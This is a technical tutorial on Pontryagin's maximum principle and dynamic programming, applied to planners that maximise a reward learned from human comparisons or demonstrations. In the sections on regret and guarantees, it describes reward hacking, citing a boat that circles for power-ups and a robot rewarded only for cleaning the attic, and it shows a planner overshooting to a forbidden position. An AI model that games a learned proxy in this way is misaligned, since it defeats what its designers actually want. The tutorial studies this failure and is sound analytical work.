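# Pontryagin's maximum principle and dynamic programming as planning methods when the reward is learned

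## The planning problem and what a guarantee means

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time so that it collects as much reward, or as little penalty, as possible. Typical problems are sending a rocket to the moon on the least fuel and deciding how fast to spend one's savings. Reinforcement learning, in which a computer program improves its behaviour by trial and error, addresses the same kind of problem, usually with less knowledge of the system. The two classical methods of optimal control are Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives conditions that a best plan must satisfy, and dynamic programming, which computes a value for every state the system could be in. Both date from the 1950s. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming at the RAND Corporation, a research institute serving the United States military, and Lev Pontryagin, Vladimir Boltyanskii and Revaz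 Gamkrelidze published the first version of the maximum principle in Moscow in 1956. *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012) describes mathematicians in both places working on the same air-force question of how to fly a fighter to an interception in the least time.

Both methods start from a reward that somebody has written down. Designers of AI systems often cannot write down what they want, so they fit a reward function to human judgements and have the planner maximise that instead. The planner's mathematics stays the same, but a result proved for the fitted function does not automatically hold for what the designers wanted, and the question is how much of it does.

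### States, actions, plans and policies

A *state* x describes the system fully enough that the state and the later actions together determine what happens next. Liberzon (2011), a textbook on optimal control, gives the example of a car on a straight road whose driver sets the acceleration. The state is the car's position and velocity, because a parked car and a speeding one can be in the same place and have different futures even under the same acceleration. An *action* u is what the planner chooses at each moment, here the acceleration. The *dynamics* x' = f(x, u) give the rate of change of the state, x', for each state and action. The *horizon* T is the time at which the problem ends.

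The *return* J is the total reward along a trajectory. It usually has two parts, a running reward r that accumulates along the way and a terminal reward g for where the system ends up:

J = g(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ r(x(t), u(t)) dt.

If time moves in steps, the integral becomes a sum, and many authors weight the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. In continuous time, the corresponding weight is e^(−ρt). Discounting matters most when the horizon is infinite because, as Kohn (2009) points out in *A Brief Introduction to Optimal Control*, the total could easily be infinite without it. When outcomes are random, J is the average return.

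A *plan*, or open-loop control, is a sequence of actions fixed in advance from one starting state. A *policy*, or closed-loop (feedback) control, is a rule that gives an action for every state. For example, "walk north for three minutes" is a plan, and "wherever you are, walk towards the nearest point of the shore" is a policy. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system, a best plan and a best policy earn the same return from the plan's starting state. If a gust of wind pushes the system off course, the policy still gives an action for the new state, but the plan's remaining actions were chosen for different states. Plans take less computation, though, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot can recover much of the lost robustness by tracking the plan with a feedback controller or by replanning as it goes.

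A planning problem may have no best solution, or it may have several. Kohn adds that if returns are bounded above, the optimal value is well defined even when no action sequence achieves it, and action sequences can come arbitrarily close to it.

### An example to carry along

In a simple example, a point starts at x = 0 on a line and moves at a velocity u that the planner chooses, so x' = u. The horizon is 2. The terminal reward is 1 − (x(2) − 1)², which is largest when the point finishes at 1. The running reward is −u²/2 per unit of time, which penalizes movement.

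Suppose the planner has decided to finish at some position y. The cost grows with the square of the speed, so for a fixed distance a steady speed is cheapest. (Covering 0.8 in the first half of the time and then resting costs 0.32; covering it steadily costs 0.16.) The steady speed is y/2, and over two units of time it costs y²/4. The return of a constant-speed plan that ends at y is therefore

J(y) = 1 − (y − 1)² − y²/4 = 0.8 − 1.25(y − 0.8)².

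The best end point is 0.8, with a return of 0.8. Going to 1 collects the whole terminal reward, but a movement penalty of 0.25 reduces the return to 0.75. Doing nothing and overshooting to 1.6 both return 0. Pontryagin's method, which uses the costate, and Bellman's, which uses the value function, both find the best end point.

This problem is easy because the reward is smooth and has a single peak, which we can find with school algebra. The example will be useful later because a difficult search cannot be the cause of anything that goes wrong when the reward changes.

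### Where a learned reward comes from

The *true reward* is the quantity the designers want maximised. The planner has no direct access to it, so it maximises a *learned reward*, or proxy, which is a function fitted to data. The data are mostly of two kinds.

With comparisons, a person looks at two answers from a chatbot, or two stretches of a robot's behaviour, and picks the better one. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the difference in their rewards:

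P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

Training searches for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that such data can only identify differences in reward, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality. The signal can also be faint. A judge in the example who chose according to the formula would prefer the best plan to standing still 69% of the time, but finishing at 1 to finishing at 0.5 only 52% of the time. The choices are therefore nearly random close to the optimum, where a planner most needs to know which direction is better.

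In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task and the learner infers a reward that would explain the performance. Experts make mistakes, and according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the features available to the learner inevitably miss things the expert cared about. Even a flawless demonstration doesn't fully determine the reward. Someone who walks steadily from 0 to 0.8 might be aiming at 1 with the movement cost above, or at 2 with a movement cost six times as high; both rewards make exactly that walk optimal. If the dynamics change to x' = 2u, so that each action moves the point twice as far, the best endpoint is about 0.94 under the first reward and about 1.45 under the second. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally, under a standard model of a slightly random expert,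 that demonstrations in one environment are consistent with a whole family of rewards, and that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity.

### Regret and reward hacking

*Regret* is the true return of the best possible behaviour minus the true return of the behaviour chosen. It is never negative, and it is zero only for a best behaviour. Regret depends on which behaviours are compared. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) compares a policy with the best one in a class chosen beforehand. If the class in the running example contained only plans that stop at or before 0.4, the best of them would have zero regret within the class but earn 0.2 less than the best available plan. Here, "best possible" means the best of all available behaviours unless a source restricts the set.

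*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores high on the learned reward and low on the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. The paper defines two rewards as hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In one example, a household robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its proxy reward counts only the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms earns more of the true reward.

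That definition covers possible failures, including ones no planner would ever produce. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead considers the policy that optimisation actually produces. It compares this policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving, on which the proxy tracks the true reward reasonably well. A policy optimised for the proxy counts as reward hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's. This is closer to the everyday sense of the term, but it means that a policy can have large regret without hacking the reward. This happens when a planner optimises hard and only matches the base policy's true return, although a much higher one was achievable.

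### Three different claims called guarantees

Papers on planning and control use the word "guarantee" for claims that have little to do with one another.

A *planning guarantee* is the claim that the planner found a best solution for the reward it was given. Gammelli and colleagues take "optimal" to mean better than or equal to every admissible alternative, while Liberzon's opening statement of the problem also allows a control that is best only among its neighbours. Under either definition, the guarantee covers only what the reward formula includes. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a racing car whose objective is to minimise lap time. The solution is to drive at full throttle and steer at the physical limits, and passenger comfort suffers because the objective doesn't include it.

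A *regret guarantee* is the claim that the chosen behaviour's return on the true reward is close to the best achievable. Designers usually care about this guarantee, but it requires a further assumption about how close the learned reward is to the true one, which more search cannot establish.

A *safety guarantee* is the claim that the system never enters a forbidden state. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, defines it through forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside for all later time. According to Kim, a penalty for unsafe states is not a guarantee, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it, and neither is a record of a million successful trials, because the next one may fail. Steering away from forbidden states at the last moment is not enough either, because it may already be too late to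 avoid them. A vehicle heading for a wall at speed v, with maximum braking b, needs a distance of at least v²/(2b) to stop, so braking can't prevent a collision if the vehicle is any closer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) similarly states that a stochastic system has a largest set of states from which permanent safety is possible, and that no fixed policy can stay safe with certainty from outside it.

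The example shows how much the three claims differ. Suppose the true target is at position 1 and positions beyond 1.5 are forbidden. The learned reward penalizes movement correctly but places the target at 2.

| Constant-speed plan ending at | Learned return | True return | Regret | Avoids forbidden positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standing still) | −3 | 0 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | yes |
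| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.61 | yes |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | no |

With no limit on position, a perfect planner goes to 1.6, which meets the planning guarantee but no other. A worse planner that stopped halfway, at 0.8, would have had no regret. If an engineer imposes the limit of 1.5 as a hard constraint, the planner stops there. This is safe, and optimal for the learned reward within the limit, but it still loses about three quarters of the available return. Standing still is also safe, but it earns no return.

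Safety is unusually easy to guarantee in this example because the point has no inertia, so choosing u = 0 holds it wherever it is. Kim complains that some published demonstrations of safe robots rest on models of this kind. Safety is harder to guarantee when there is inertia. In either case, the guarantee is only as good as the list of forbidden states, which somebody also had to write down or learn.

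*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) separates the objective from the constraints in the same way. The survey compares families of methods by the guarantees each can offer for the running system. Several methods that learn the dynamics can come with proofs of stability or constraint satisfaction. For model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the dynamics, the survey lists "none intrinsic". Most of the proofs address uncertainty about how the system moves, and such a proof does not bound the regret caused by uncertainty about what the system should do.

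### Signs and symbols

The agent here always maximises, and a cost is a negative reward. V(x, t) denotes the *value function*, the best return attainable from state x at time t. The *costate* p(t) is a vector that prices a small change of state at time t, and where V is smooth it equals the gradient of V with respect to x along the best trajectory. The Hamiltonian combines that price with the reward of the moment:

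H = p·f + r.

In the running example, H = pu − u²/2, where pu is the future value of the movement and u²/2 is the immediate penalty for it.

Many textbooks minimise a cost L instead. Liberzon writes H = p·f − L and sets the costate equal to minus the gradient of the smallest achievable cost. Setting r = −L removes both minus signs, so H and p match those above and only V changes sign. Other authors write H = p·f + L and minimise it, so p changes sign too and the maximum principle becomes a minimum principle. Kohn maximises, but uses H for the Hamiltonian already maximised over actions and u for the value function.

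## Pontryagin's maximum principle: conditions on a single plan

The running example was easy because a steady speed is best for any end point, which left only the end point to choose. In general, a plan has an action for every moment, and changing one action changes all the states that follow. Pontryagin's maximum principle uses a costate p(t) to separate these choices. Once we know the right costate, the best action at each moment is one that maximises H at that moment alone.

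### The theorem

Take a fixed horizon T, a free end point and a set U of allowed actions. The functions f, r and g need continuous derivatives with respect to the state, and f and r must be continuous in the action. If u is a best plan and x is its trajectory, there is a costate p such that

- x' = ∂H/∂p = f(x, u), with x(0) = x₀;
- p' = −∂H/∂x = −p·∂f/∂x − ∂r/∂x, with p(T) = ∇g(x(T));
- H(x(t), p(t), u(t)) ≥ H(x(t), p(t), w) for every allowed action w, at almost every time t.

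The first line repeats the dynamics. The costate equation in the second line runs backwards from the final time, where p equals the slope of the terminal reward. A trajectory and a costate that meet all these conditions form an *extremal*. The conditions include no derivative with respect to the action, so U can be a discrete set, such as the two settings of an on/off switch.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) states the last condition for every t, while *Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations and Optimal Control Problems* (Bressan, 2011) states it for almost every t. The weaker version is correct in general. Changing the action at a single instant changes neither the trajectory nor the return, so a best plan may contain bad actions at isolated instants.

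The theorem describes a best plan but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Suppose a point starts at position x = 0, can only move at velocity 1 or −1, and loses x² per unit of time. Switching direction often enough brings the return as close to zero as you like, but no plan reaches zero. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (Caillau, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions that exclude such cases. Besides a closed and bounded set of actions and limits on growth, it requires a form of convexity: if a mixture of two actions produces an average velocity and reward, a single action must produce the same velocity and at least as much reward. The example fails this condition because an equal mixture of 1 and −1 has average velocity 0, which no single action produces.

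### The running example solved

In the running example H = pu − u²/2, which does not contain x. So p' = 0 and the costate is constant. As a function of u, H is a parabola with its peak at u = p, so the speed is constant too and the point ends at x(2) = 2p. The terminal reward 1 − (x − 1)² has slope 2(1 − x), and the end condition becomes

p = 2(1 − 2p), which gives p = 0.4.

The point moves at speed 0.4, stops at 0.8 and earns 0.8, as before.

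The learned reward has its target at 2, so the end condition is p = 2(2 − 2p). This gives p = 0.8, and the point goes to 1.6, where the true return is 0. This plan meets every condition of the theorem exactly, as the good plan did.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof changes a best plan for a very short time and tracks the consequences. Between τ − ε and τ, replace the planned action by some other action w, and leave the rest of the plan alone. Bressan calls this a needle variation. Suppose at first that there is only a terminal reward. By time τ the change has displaced the state by about εv(τ), where

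v(τ) = f(x(τ), w) − f(x(τ), u(τ)).

From then on, the perturbed plan uses the original actions, and the displacement evolves by the linearised dynamics v' = (∂f/∂x)v. By time T, it has changed the return by about ε∇g(x(T))·v(T), which cannot be positive because the original plan was optimal.

That is already a condition for optimality, but an expensive one to check, since every choice of τ and w produces another displacement to follow to the end. As Bressan points out, it is more convenient to carry the single vector ∇g(x(T)) backwards. Let p(T) = ∇g(x(T)) and p' = −p·∂f/∂x. Then p·v stays constant, because its derivative is

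p'·v + p·v' = −p·(∂f/∂x)v + p·(∂f/∂x)v = 0.

So ∇g(x(T))·v(T) equals p(τ)·v(τ), and the inequality at the end of the trajectory becomes p·f(x, w) ≤ p·f(x, u) at time τ. With no running reward, this is the maximum condition. To include the running reward, Ye adds a state variable that accumulates r, and adds its final value to the terminal reward. The costate of this variable is 1 throughout, which gives the "+ r" in H.

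In the example, moving at speed 1 instead of 0.4 for 0.1 units of time lowers H from 0.08 to −0.1, so the estimated change in return is −0.018. The actual change is −0.0216. The difference, −0.0036, is minus the square of the extra displacement of 0.06, and it shrinks much faster than the estimated change as the interval gets shorter.

The replacement w can be any allowed action, however different from u, because the change is brief enough to keep its effect small. This is why the theorem's condition is a maximum over actions and not just a zero derivative. However, the argument includes only effects proportional to ε, so it misses gains that are of order ε² or that require a large change over a long time.

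### The costate as a price

If something pushed the state by a small amount δ at time t and the planner carried on with the same actions, the return would change by about p(t)·δ. Economists call p(t) a shadow price. In the example it is 0.4 at every time, so such a push of 0.01 towards the target would raise the return by about 0.004.

In one of Ye's examples the shadow price can be compared with a market price. A trader holds cash x₁ and wheat x₂, pays c per unit of time to store each unit of wheat, and knows the market price q(t) in advance. Buying at rate u changes the holdings by x₁' = −cx₂ − qu and x₂' = u, and the aim is to maximise the final wealth x₁(T) + q(T)x₂(T). The costate of cash is 1. The costate of wheat satisfies p₂' = c and p₂(T) = q(T), so

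p₂(t) = q(T) − c(T − t),

the final price minus the storage bill still to come. In H, the coefficient of u is p₂ − q. The trader should therefore buy as fast as possible whenever wheat costs less than p₂ and sell as fast as possible whenever it costs more. If wheat will fetch 20 in six months and storage costs 1 a month, a unit in the barn today is worth 14.

When f and r don't depend explicitly on time, H is constant along an extremal and equals the gain per unit of added time from a slightly longer horizon. In the example, H is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.4²/2 = 0.08. If the planner may also choose T, the version of the theorem that Caillau and colleagues give adds the condition that H is zero at the end. In the example, no T is best, because the best return for a horizon T is 2T/(1 + 2T), which always increases with T. Subtracting 0.08 from the reward per unit of time would make T = 2 the best choice.

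Learning a reward r from comparisons of equally long stretches of behaviour leaves an additive constant in r undetermined. With a fixed horizon, this constant does not affect the plan, because the costate equation uses only the derivatives of r. But if the planner also decides when to stop, the constant affects that decision.

### Shooting for the right costate

In the running example the end condition was one linear equation, but it is usually the hard part. We know the state at the start, but the costate is specified only at the end, where it depends on the final state. In the *shooting method*, we first write the maximising action as a function of x and p. We then guess p(0) and integrate the state and costate equations forwards together, using that action throughout. At time T, we compare p(T) with ∇g(x(T)), correct the guess, and repeat until they agree. The correction normally comes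 from Newton's method, which estimates how fast the mismatch changes with the guess and picks the next guess where the mismatch should be zero.

Suppose the first guess in the example is p(0) = 1. The point then moves at speed 1 and finishes at 2, where the terminal reward has slope −2. The costate is still 1, so the mismatch is 3. The mismatch rises by 5 for each unit increase in p(0), so Newton's method lowers the guess by 3/5 to 0.4, which makes the mismatch zero.

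Shooting takes only one correction here because the problem is linear. According to Caillau and colleagues, shooting is extremely fast and accurate when it converges, but finding a good first guess "may be a real challenge". Small errors in p(0) can grow enormously over the horizon. If the dynamics are x' = x + u, with the same penalty on u and a horizon of 10, an error of 0.001 in p(0) moves the end point by about 11. In theory, Newton's method can still correct this error. With nonlinear dynamics, the same growth can move the trajectory into a region where the mismatch gives no useful correction. Different first guesses can also converge to different extremals, as Caillau and colleagues found for a boat steering round an obstacle.

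One remedy is to solve an easier version of the problem first and introduce the difficult term gradually. Another is to cut the horizon into pieces and require the solutions on them to join up. For long horizons, the best trajectory often stays close to a steady state except near the beginning and the end. In that case, Caillau and colleagues guess the state and costate at the midpoint, where the steady state is a good approximation, and integrate forward and backward from there.

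A rougher method can also provide the guess. Caillau and colleagues plan the ascent of a rocket that should go as high as possible with limited fuel and a speed limit. They first divide the flight into 100 time steps and solve an ordinary optimisation problem with about 400 variables. The solution has four phases: full thrust, intermediate thrust, just enough thrust to stay at the speed limit, and engine off. These phases, and the approximate costate that the solution also provides, give them a good starting point for a shooting problem with only seven unknowns (three initial costates, three switching times and the total flight time).

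### Abnormal extremals and singular arcs

When the end state must satisfy a constraint, the theorem needs an extra constant. *Lecture 4. Misc topics on MP and the proof of the MP*, from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), multiplies the cost in the Hamiltonian by either −1 or 0. For a planner that maximises reward, the Hamiltonian is then H = p·f + λr, with λ equal to 1 or 0. An extremal with λ = 0 is called *abnormal*, and its conditions do not involve the reward.

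This happens when the constraint leaves no way to improve the plan, whatever the reward. Suppose x' = u², the point must start and finish at 0, and the running reward is u. Standing still is the only plan that satisfies the constraint. With λ = 1, H = pu² + u has slope 1 at u = 0, so standing still does not maximise it. With λ = 0 and p = −1, H = −u² and standing still does maximise it, but this would be true for any other reward too. Ye calls the principle useless in the abnormal case. The problem doesn't arise with a free end point, because λ = 0 would make p zero at the end and hence at all times, and the theorem doesn't allow p and λ both to vanish.

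A *singular arc* is a stretch of time on which the maximum condition does not determine the action. If H is linear in u, the sign of u's coefficient normally decides between the largest and the smallest allowed action, but where the coefficient stays at zero, every action maximises H. Bressan gives an example with x₁' = u, x₂' = −x₁ and x₃' = x₂ − x₁², in which u lies between −1 and 1, all three states start at 0, and the aim is to maximise x₃(T). The coefficient of u is p₁, and differentiating it twice gives p₁'' = 2u − 1. While p₁ stays at zero, p₁'' is also zero, which requires u = 1/2. The full solution is u = −1 for the first third of the time and u = 1/2 afterwards. To see why, integrate by parts to write the return as the integral of −(T − t)x₁ − x₁². This integrand is largest at each moment when x₁ = −(T − t)/2. Since x₁ starts above that line, it decreases as fast as allowed until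 it meets the line at T/3, then follows it with u = 1/2, the line's slope.

### Why an extremal need not be a good plan

Bressan also gives an example of an extremal that is the worst possible plan. Let x₁' = u and x₂' = x₁², with both states starting at 0 and u between −1 and 1. The aim is to maximise x₂(T). The plan u = 0 keeps both states at 0. Along this plan, the costate p = (0, 1) satisfies the costate equation and its end condition, and H = p₁u + p₂x₁² is zero for every action, so u = 0 maximises it. But x₂ can never decrease, and any movement makes x₂(T) positive. The two best plans are u = 1 throughout and u = −1 throughout, each of which gives x₂(T) = T³/3.

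The proof above shows how this can happen. Moving at speed 1 for a short time ε and then stopping leaves x₁ at ε, which adds roughly ε²T to the return. A needle variation measures only the part of the gain proportional to ε, which is zero here. So the conditions are necessary for a plan to be best but not sufficient, and a plan that meets them may still be bad.

### Concavity makes the conditions sufficient

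For some problems every extremal is a global optimum. Mangasarian's theorem requires H to be concave in the state and action jointly, with p(t) held at the extremal's costate. Arrow's theorem is more general and requires only that the *maximised Hamiltonian*

H⁰(x, p) = max over w in U of H(x, p, w)

be concave in x, as Belyakov (2019), in *On a sufficient condition for infinite horizon optimal control problems*, summarises the two. With a finite horizon and a free end point, the terminal reward g must be concave as well. (A concave function lies below each of its tangents.)

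The argument for Arrow's version is short. Let x\*, u\* and p be the extremal, and let u be any other plan with trajectory x. The slope of H⁰ at x\* is −p', by the costate equation. Since H⁰ lies below its tangent,

H(x, p, u) ≤ H⁰(x, p) ≤ H(x\*, p, u\*) − p'·(x − x\*).

The running reward is r = H − p·x'. Subtracting p·x' and integrating over the horizon therefore gives

J(u) − J(u\*) ≤ g(x(T)) − g(x\*(T)) − p(T)·(x(T) − x\*(T)).

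Because p(T) is the slope of g at x\*(T), the right-hand side is g minus its tangent at that point. This difference is never positive when g is concave, so no other plan beats u\*.

The running example and Bressan's singular arc pass both tests. The theorems differ when the running example's penalty on movement is replaced by a reward of u² and the speed is limited to 1. Then H = pu + u² is convex in u, so Mangasarian's theorem does not apply. The maximised Hamiltonian is |p| + 1, which doesn't depend on x, so Arrow's theorem does apply. An optimal plan is to drive at full speed, forwards for 1.5 units of time and backwards for 0.5, finishing on the target.

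In the example with the worst possible plan, the reward x₂(T) is linear and thus concave, but the dynamics make H convex, because H contains p·f and f includes x₁². So a concave reward does not guarantee a concave H when the dynamics are nonlinear. A reward fitted with a neural network will rarely be concave anyway.

Arrow's condition also works locally. *Optimal control problems with free right end point* (2025) requires concavity only within a fixed distance of the candidate path, and the inequality above then holds for all paths that stay within that distance. *Optimal control of counter-terrorism tactics* (2025) likewise restricts the condition to a neighbourhood of the candidate to obtain a local optimum. Both approaches require knowing how H curves in a region around the plan, which the extremal alone doesn't show.

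The learned reward with its target at 2 is also concave, so by Arrow's theorem the trip to 1.6 is a global optimum for that reward.

### Conjugate points

Where concavity fails, second derivatives can still establish a local optimum. In ordinary calculus, a point with zero slope is a local maximum if the second derivative is negative. The corresponding test in optimal control is to check for a *conjugate time*. Neighbouring extremals start from the same state with slightly different initial costates. At a conjugate time, some of them meet again to first order, meaning that some change in the initial costate has no first-order effect on the state. Caillau and colleagues state that, under suitable regularity assumptions, an extremal is locally optimal until its first conjugate time and not afterwards. "Locally" here means in comparison with plans whose actions stay close to the original ones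 at all times. In practice, one computes a determinant along the trajectory and checks whether it reaches zero.

Suppose a point with x' = u must start and finish at 0 and receives a reward of x²/2 − u²/2 per unit of time, which increases with distance from 0 and decreases with speed. Standing still, with p = 0, is an extremal for every horizon T. The neighbouring extremals, x(t) = p(0) sin t, all return to 0 at t = π. If T < π, every excursion has a negative total reward, so standing still is optimal. If T > π, the excursion a sin(πt/T) has a total reward of a²T(1 − π²/T²)/4, which is positive for any nonzero a, however small. Standing still satisfies the maximum principle in both cases, so the principle can't show whether it is optimal. The concavity theorems can't establish optimality for the shorter horizons either, because they require the maximised Hamiltonian to be concave in x, and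 here it is p²/2 + x²/2, which is convex.

Conjugate times also affect the computation. In the simplest setting, with fixed end points and unrestricted actions, Newton's method in the shooting procedure is well posed exactly when T is not a conjugate time. Caillau and colleagues add that there is still no complete theory for trajectories that, like their rocket's, combine singular arcs with limits on states and actions.

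### Backpropagation computes the costate

A planner on a computer usually works in discrete steps. Let x₍k+1₎ = F(x₍k₎, u₍k₎), and let the return be g(x₍N₎) plus the sum of the rewards r(x₍k₎, u₍k₎) for k = 0 to N − 1. Write p₍k₎ for the derivative of the return with respect to x₍k₎ when the actions stay fixed. The chain rule gives

p₍N₎ = ∇g(x₍N₎),

p₍k₎ = ∂r/∂x + p₍k+1₎·∂F/∂x,

∂J/∂u₍k₎ = ∂r/∂u + p₍k+1₎·∂F/∂u,

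with the derivatives of r and F taken at step k. This is backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks. A forward pass records the states and a backward pass multiplies the derivatives together. If each step has length h, then F = x + hf and the reward per step is hr, so the second line becomes

p₍k₎ = p₍k+1₎ + h(p₍k+1₎·∂f/∂x + ∂r/∂x),

which is the costate equation p' = −∂H/∂x cut into steps. The gradient with respect to an action is h·∂H/∂u. Anyone who backpropagates a learned reward through a differentiable model of the world is therefore computing a costate, whether or not they use the word.

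Ye uses the continuous version to train a neural network that outputs the action at each time. Solving forward once for the state and backward once for the costate gives the gradient for all the network's parameters, which gradient ascent then uses to search for a local maximum. The method doesn't need to guess p(0), because it computes the costate for the current plan, whether or not that plan is optimal. In the running example, a plan with constant speed u has costate 2(1 − 2u), so the gradient per unit of time is p − u = 2 − 5u. If the speed starts at 0 and each step adds a tenth of this gradient, it goes through 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 on its way to 0.4.

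Gradient ascent stops when, at every step of the plan, either ∂H/∂u = 0 or the action is at the edge of its range and the slope points outwards. This condition, called *stationarity*, is weaker than maximising H. Without the terminal reward, the example has p = 0. If its running reward is r(u) = −3u⁴ + 5u³ − 1.5u², then r has a local maximum of 0 at u = 0 and a higher one of 0.5 at u = 1, with a local minimum between them at u = 0.25. Ascent from any constant speed between 0 and 0.25 converges to u = 0, where no small change in speed raises the return. But H is 0.5 higher at u = 1, so the plan fails the maximum condition, and even a brief burst at speed 1 would raise the return.

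In discrete time the maximum condition isn't necessary in general, because a step has a fixed length and the needle argument needs an arbitrarily short one. Suppose a single step goes from 0 to x₁ = u, with a terminal reward of −u² and a running reward of u²/2. The total is −u²/2, so the best action is 0. At that action the costate is 0 and H = u²/2, so the best action minimises H, and only the stationarity condition still holds.

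With enough concavity, a planner needs only stationarity. If H is jointly concave in the state and action, a stationary action maximises it, and Belyakov notes that the proof of Mangasarian's theorem can omit the maximum condition. *Convexity of the Objective Functional on Some Optimal Control Problems* (Krastev, 2006) proves a stronger result for minimisation. In the signs used here, if H is jointly concave for the costate of every allowed plan, not just the candidate's, then the return is a concave function of the plan and every local maximum is global. Without concavity, a zero gradient means only that small changes to the actions don't change the learned return to first order.

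## Dynamic programming: a value for every state

The maximum principle gives conditions that a single plan must satisfy to be optimal, but a bad plan can satisfy them too. Dynamic programming computes the best return achievable from every possible state, which determines the best action in each one. This takes much more computation, but it produces a policy that is globally optimal for the reward supplied.

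### The principle of optimality

A task with 20 stages and ten possible actions at each has 10²⁰ possible plans, far too many to try one by one. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, attributed this difficulty to "a demand for too much information". We don't need to choose the action for stage 15 at the start, because a policy will give it once we reach that stage. Bellman based policies on the *principle of optimality*: whatever the first decisions were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the resulting state.

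The proof is by contradiction. If the last part of a best plan were not the best available from the state where it begins, replacing it with a better one would raise the total without changing the rewards already collected, so the original plan would not have been the best. Kohn points out that this argument relies on the return being the sum of what is collected before that state and what is collected from it onward.

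In discrete time, let V₍k₎(x) be the best return attainable from state x at step k, with dynamics x₍k+1₎ = F(x₍k₎, u₍k₎) as before. The principle gives the *Bellman equation*:

V₍N₎(x) = g(x),

V₍k₎(x) = max over w in U of [r(x, w) + V₍k+1₎(F(x, w))].

The computation starts at the last step and works backwards, and it must find the global maximum over actions. With 1,000 states, the 20-stage task needs 200,000 evaluations of the bracket. Each step uses only the values from the step after it, but the planner must also store the maximising action for every state and step, because the table of these actions is the policy.

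In the running example, take two steps of length 1, so that x₍k+1₎ = x₍k₎ + u₍k₎ and each step subtracts u²/2 from the reward. The value at the end is V₂(x) = 1 − (1 − x)². With one step left, the best move is 2(1 − x)/3, which gives V₁(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²/3. With two steps left, the best move is 2(1 − x)/5, which gives V₀(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²/5. Starting from 0, the point moves 0.4 twice, and the total reward is 0.8.

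The Bellman equation is also sufficient for optimality. Richards (2023), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*, proves this by adding up inequalities. If V satisfies the equation everywhere, then along any plan

V₍k₎(x₍k₎) ≥ r(x₍k₎, u₍k₎) + V₍k+1₎(x₍k+1₎).

Summing the inequalities over all steps cancels the intermediate values and shows that no plan's return can exceed V₀(x₀). If every action attains the maximum, each inequality is an equality, so the policy's return is exactly V₀(x₀).

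The Bellman equation rules out the plan of standing still in the earlier example, where x₁' = u and x₂' = x₁². That plan satisfied the maximum principle even though it was the worst possible one. With steps of length h, moving at full speed from x₁ = 0 in the second-to-last step brings x₁ to h, and the last step then adds h³ to x₂, while standing still adds nothing. Needle variations miss a gain this small, but the Bellman equation accounts for it because it compares the returns themselves.

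When outcomes are random, the only change is to replace the value of the next state with its average over the possible next states. A policy can then earn strictly more reward than any plan, because its actions can depend on what has happened.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

In continuous time, consider a short step of length h. Up to terms much smaller than h,

V(x, t) = max over w in U of [h·r(x, w) + V(x + h·f(x, w), t + h)].

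If V is smooth, the last term is approximately V(x, t) + h(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, w)). Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation*:

∂V/∂t + max over w in U of [∇V·f(x, w) + r(x, w)] = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x).

The bracket is the Hamiltonian with ∇V in place of the costate. Bellman had already derived this limit in the 1954 paper for problems with no terminal reward, assuming that the necessary derivatives exist. For an infinite horizon with discount weight e^(−ρt), V no longer depends on time and the equation becomes ρV = H⁰(x, ∇V), where H⁰ is the maximised Hamiltonian.

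The HJB equation is a partial differential equation over all states and times, and is much harder to solve than the costate equation, which is an ordinary differential equation along one trajectory. Checking a proposed solution to the HJB equation is easier than finding one.

### The verification theorem

Suppose somebody proposes a continuously differentiable function W that satisfies the HJB equation everywhere and equals g at time T. Take any plan u starting from x at time t, with trajectory x(s). By the chain rule and the HJB equation,

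dW(x(s), s)/ds = ∂W/∂t + ∇W·f(x(s), u(s)) ≤ −r(x(s), u(s)).

Integrating from t to T gives

g(x(T)) + ∫ₜᵀ r(x(s), u(s)) ds ≤ W(x, t).

The left-hand side is the plan's return, so no plan has a return greater than W(x, t). If a policy always chooses an action that attains the maximum in the HJB equation, the inequality becomes an equality and the policy's return is exactly W(x, t). So W is the value function, and the policy is globally optimal from every starting state.

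The proof requires the policy to produce a well-defined trajectory and W to be smooth. It doesn't require concavity or assume that a best plan exists. Many value functions have kinks, and for those the theory uses generalised solutions of the equation.

### The running example as a policy

In the running example a steady speed is best from any state, so the planner only has to choose the end point z:

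V(x, t) = max over z of [1 − (1 − z)² − (z − x)²/(2(2 − t))] = 1 − (1 − x)²/(5 − 2t).

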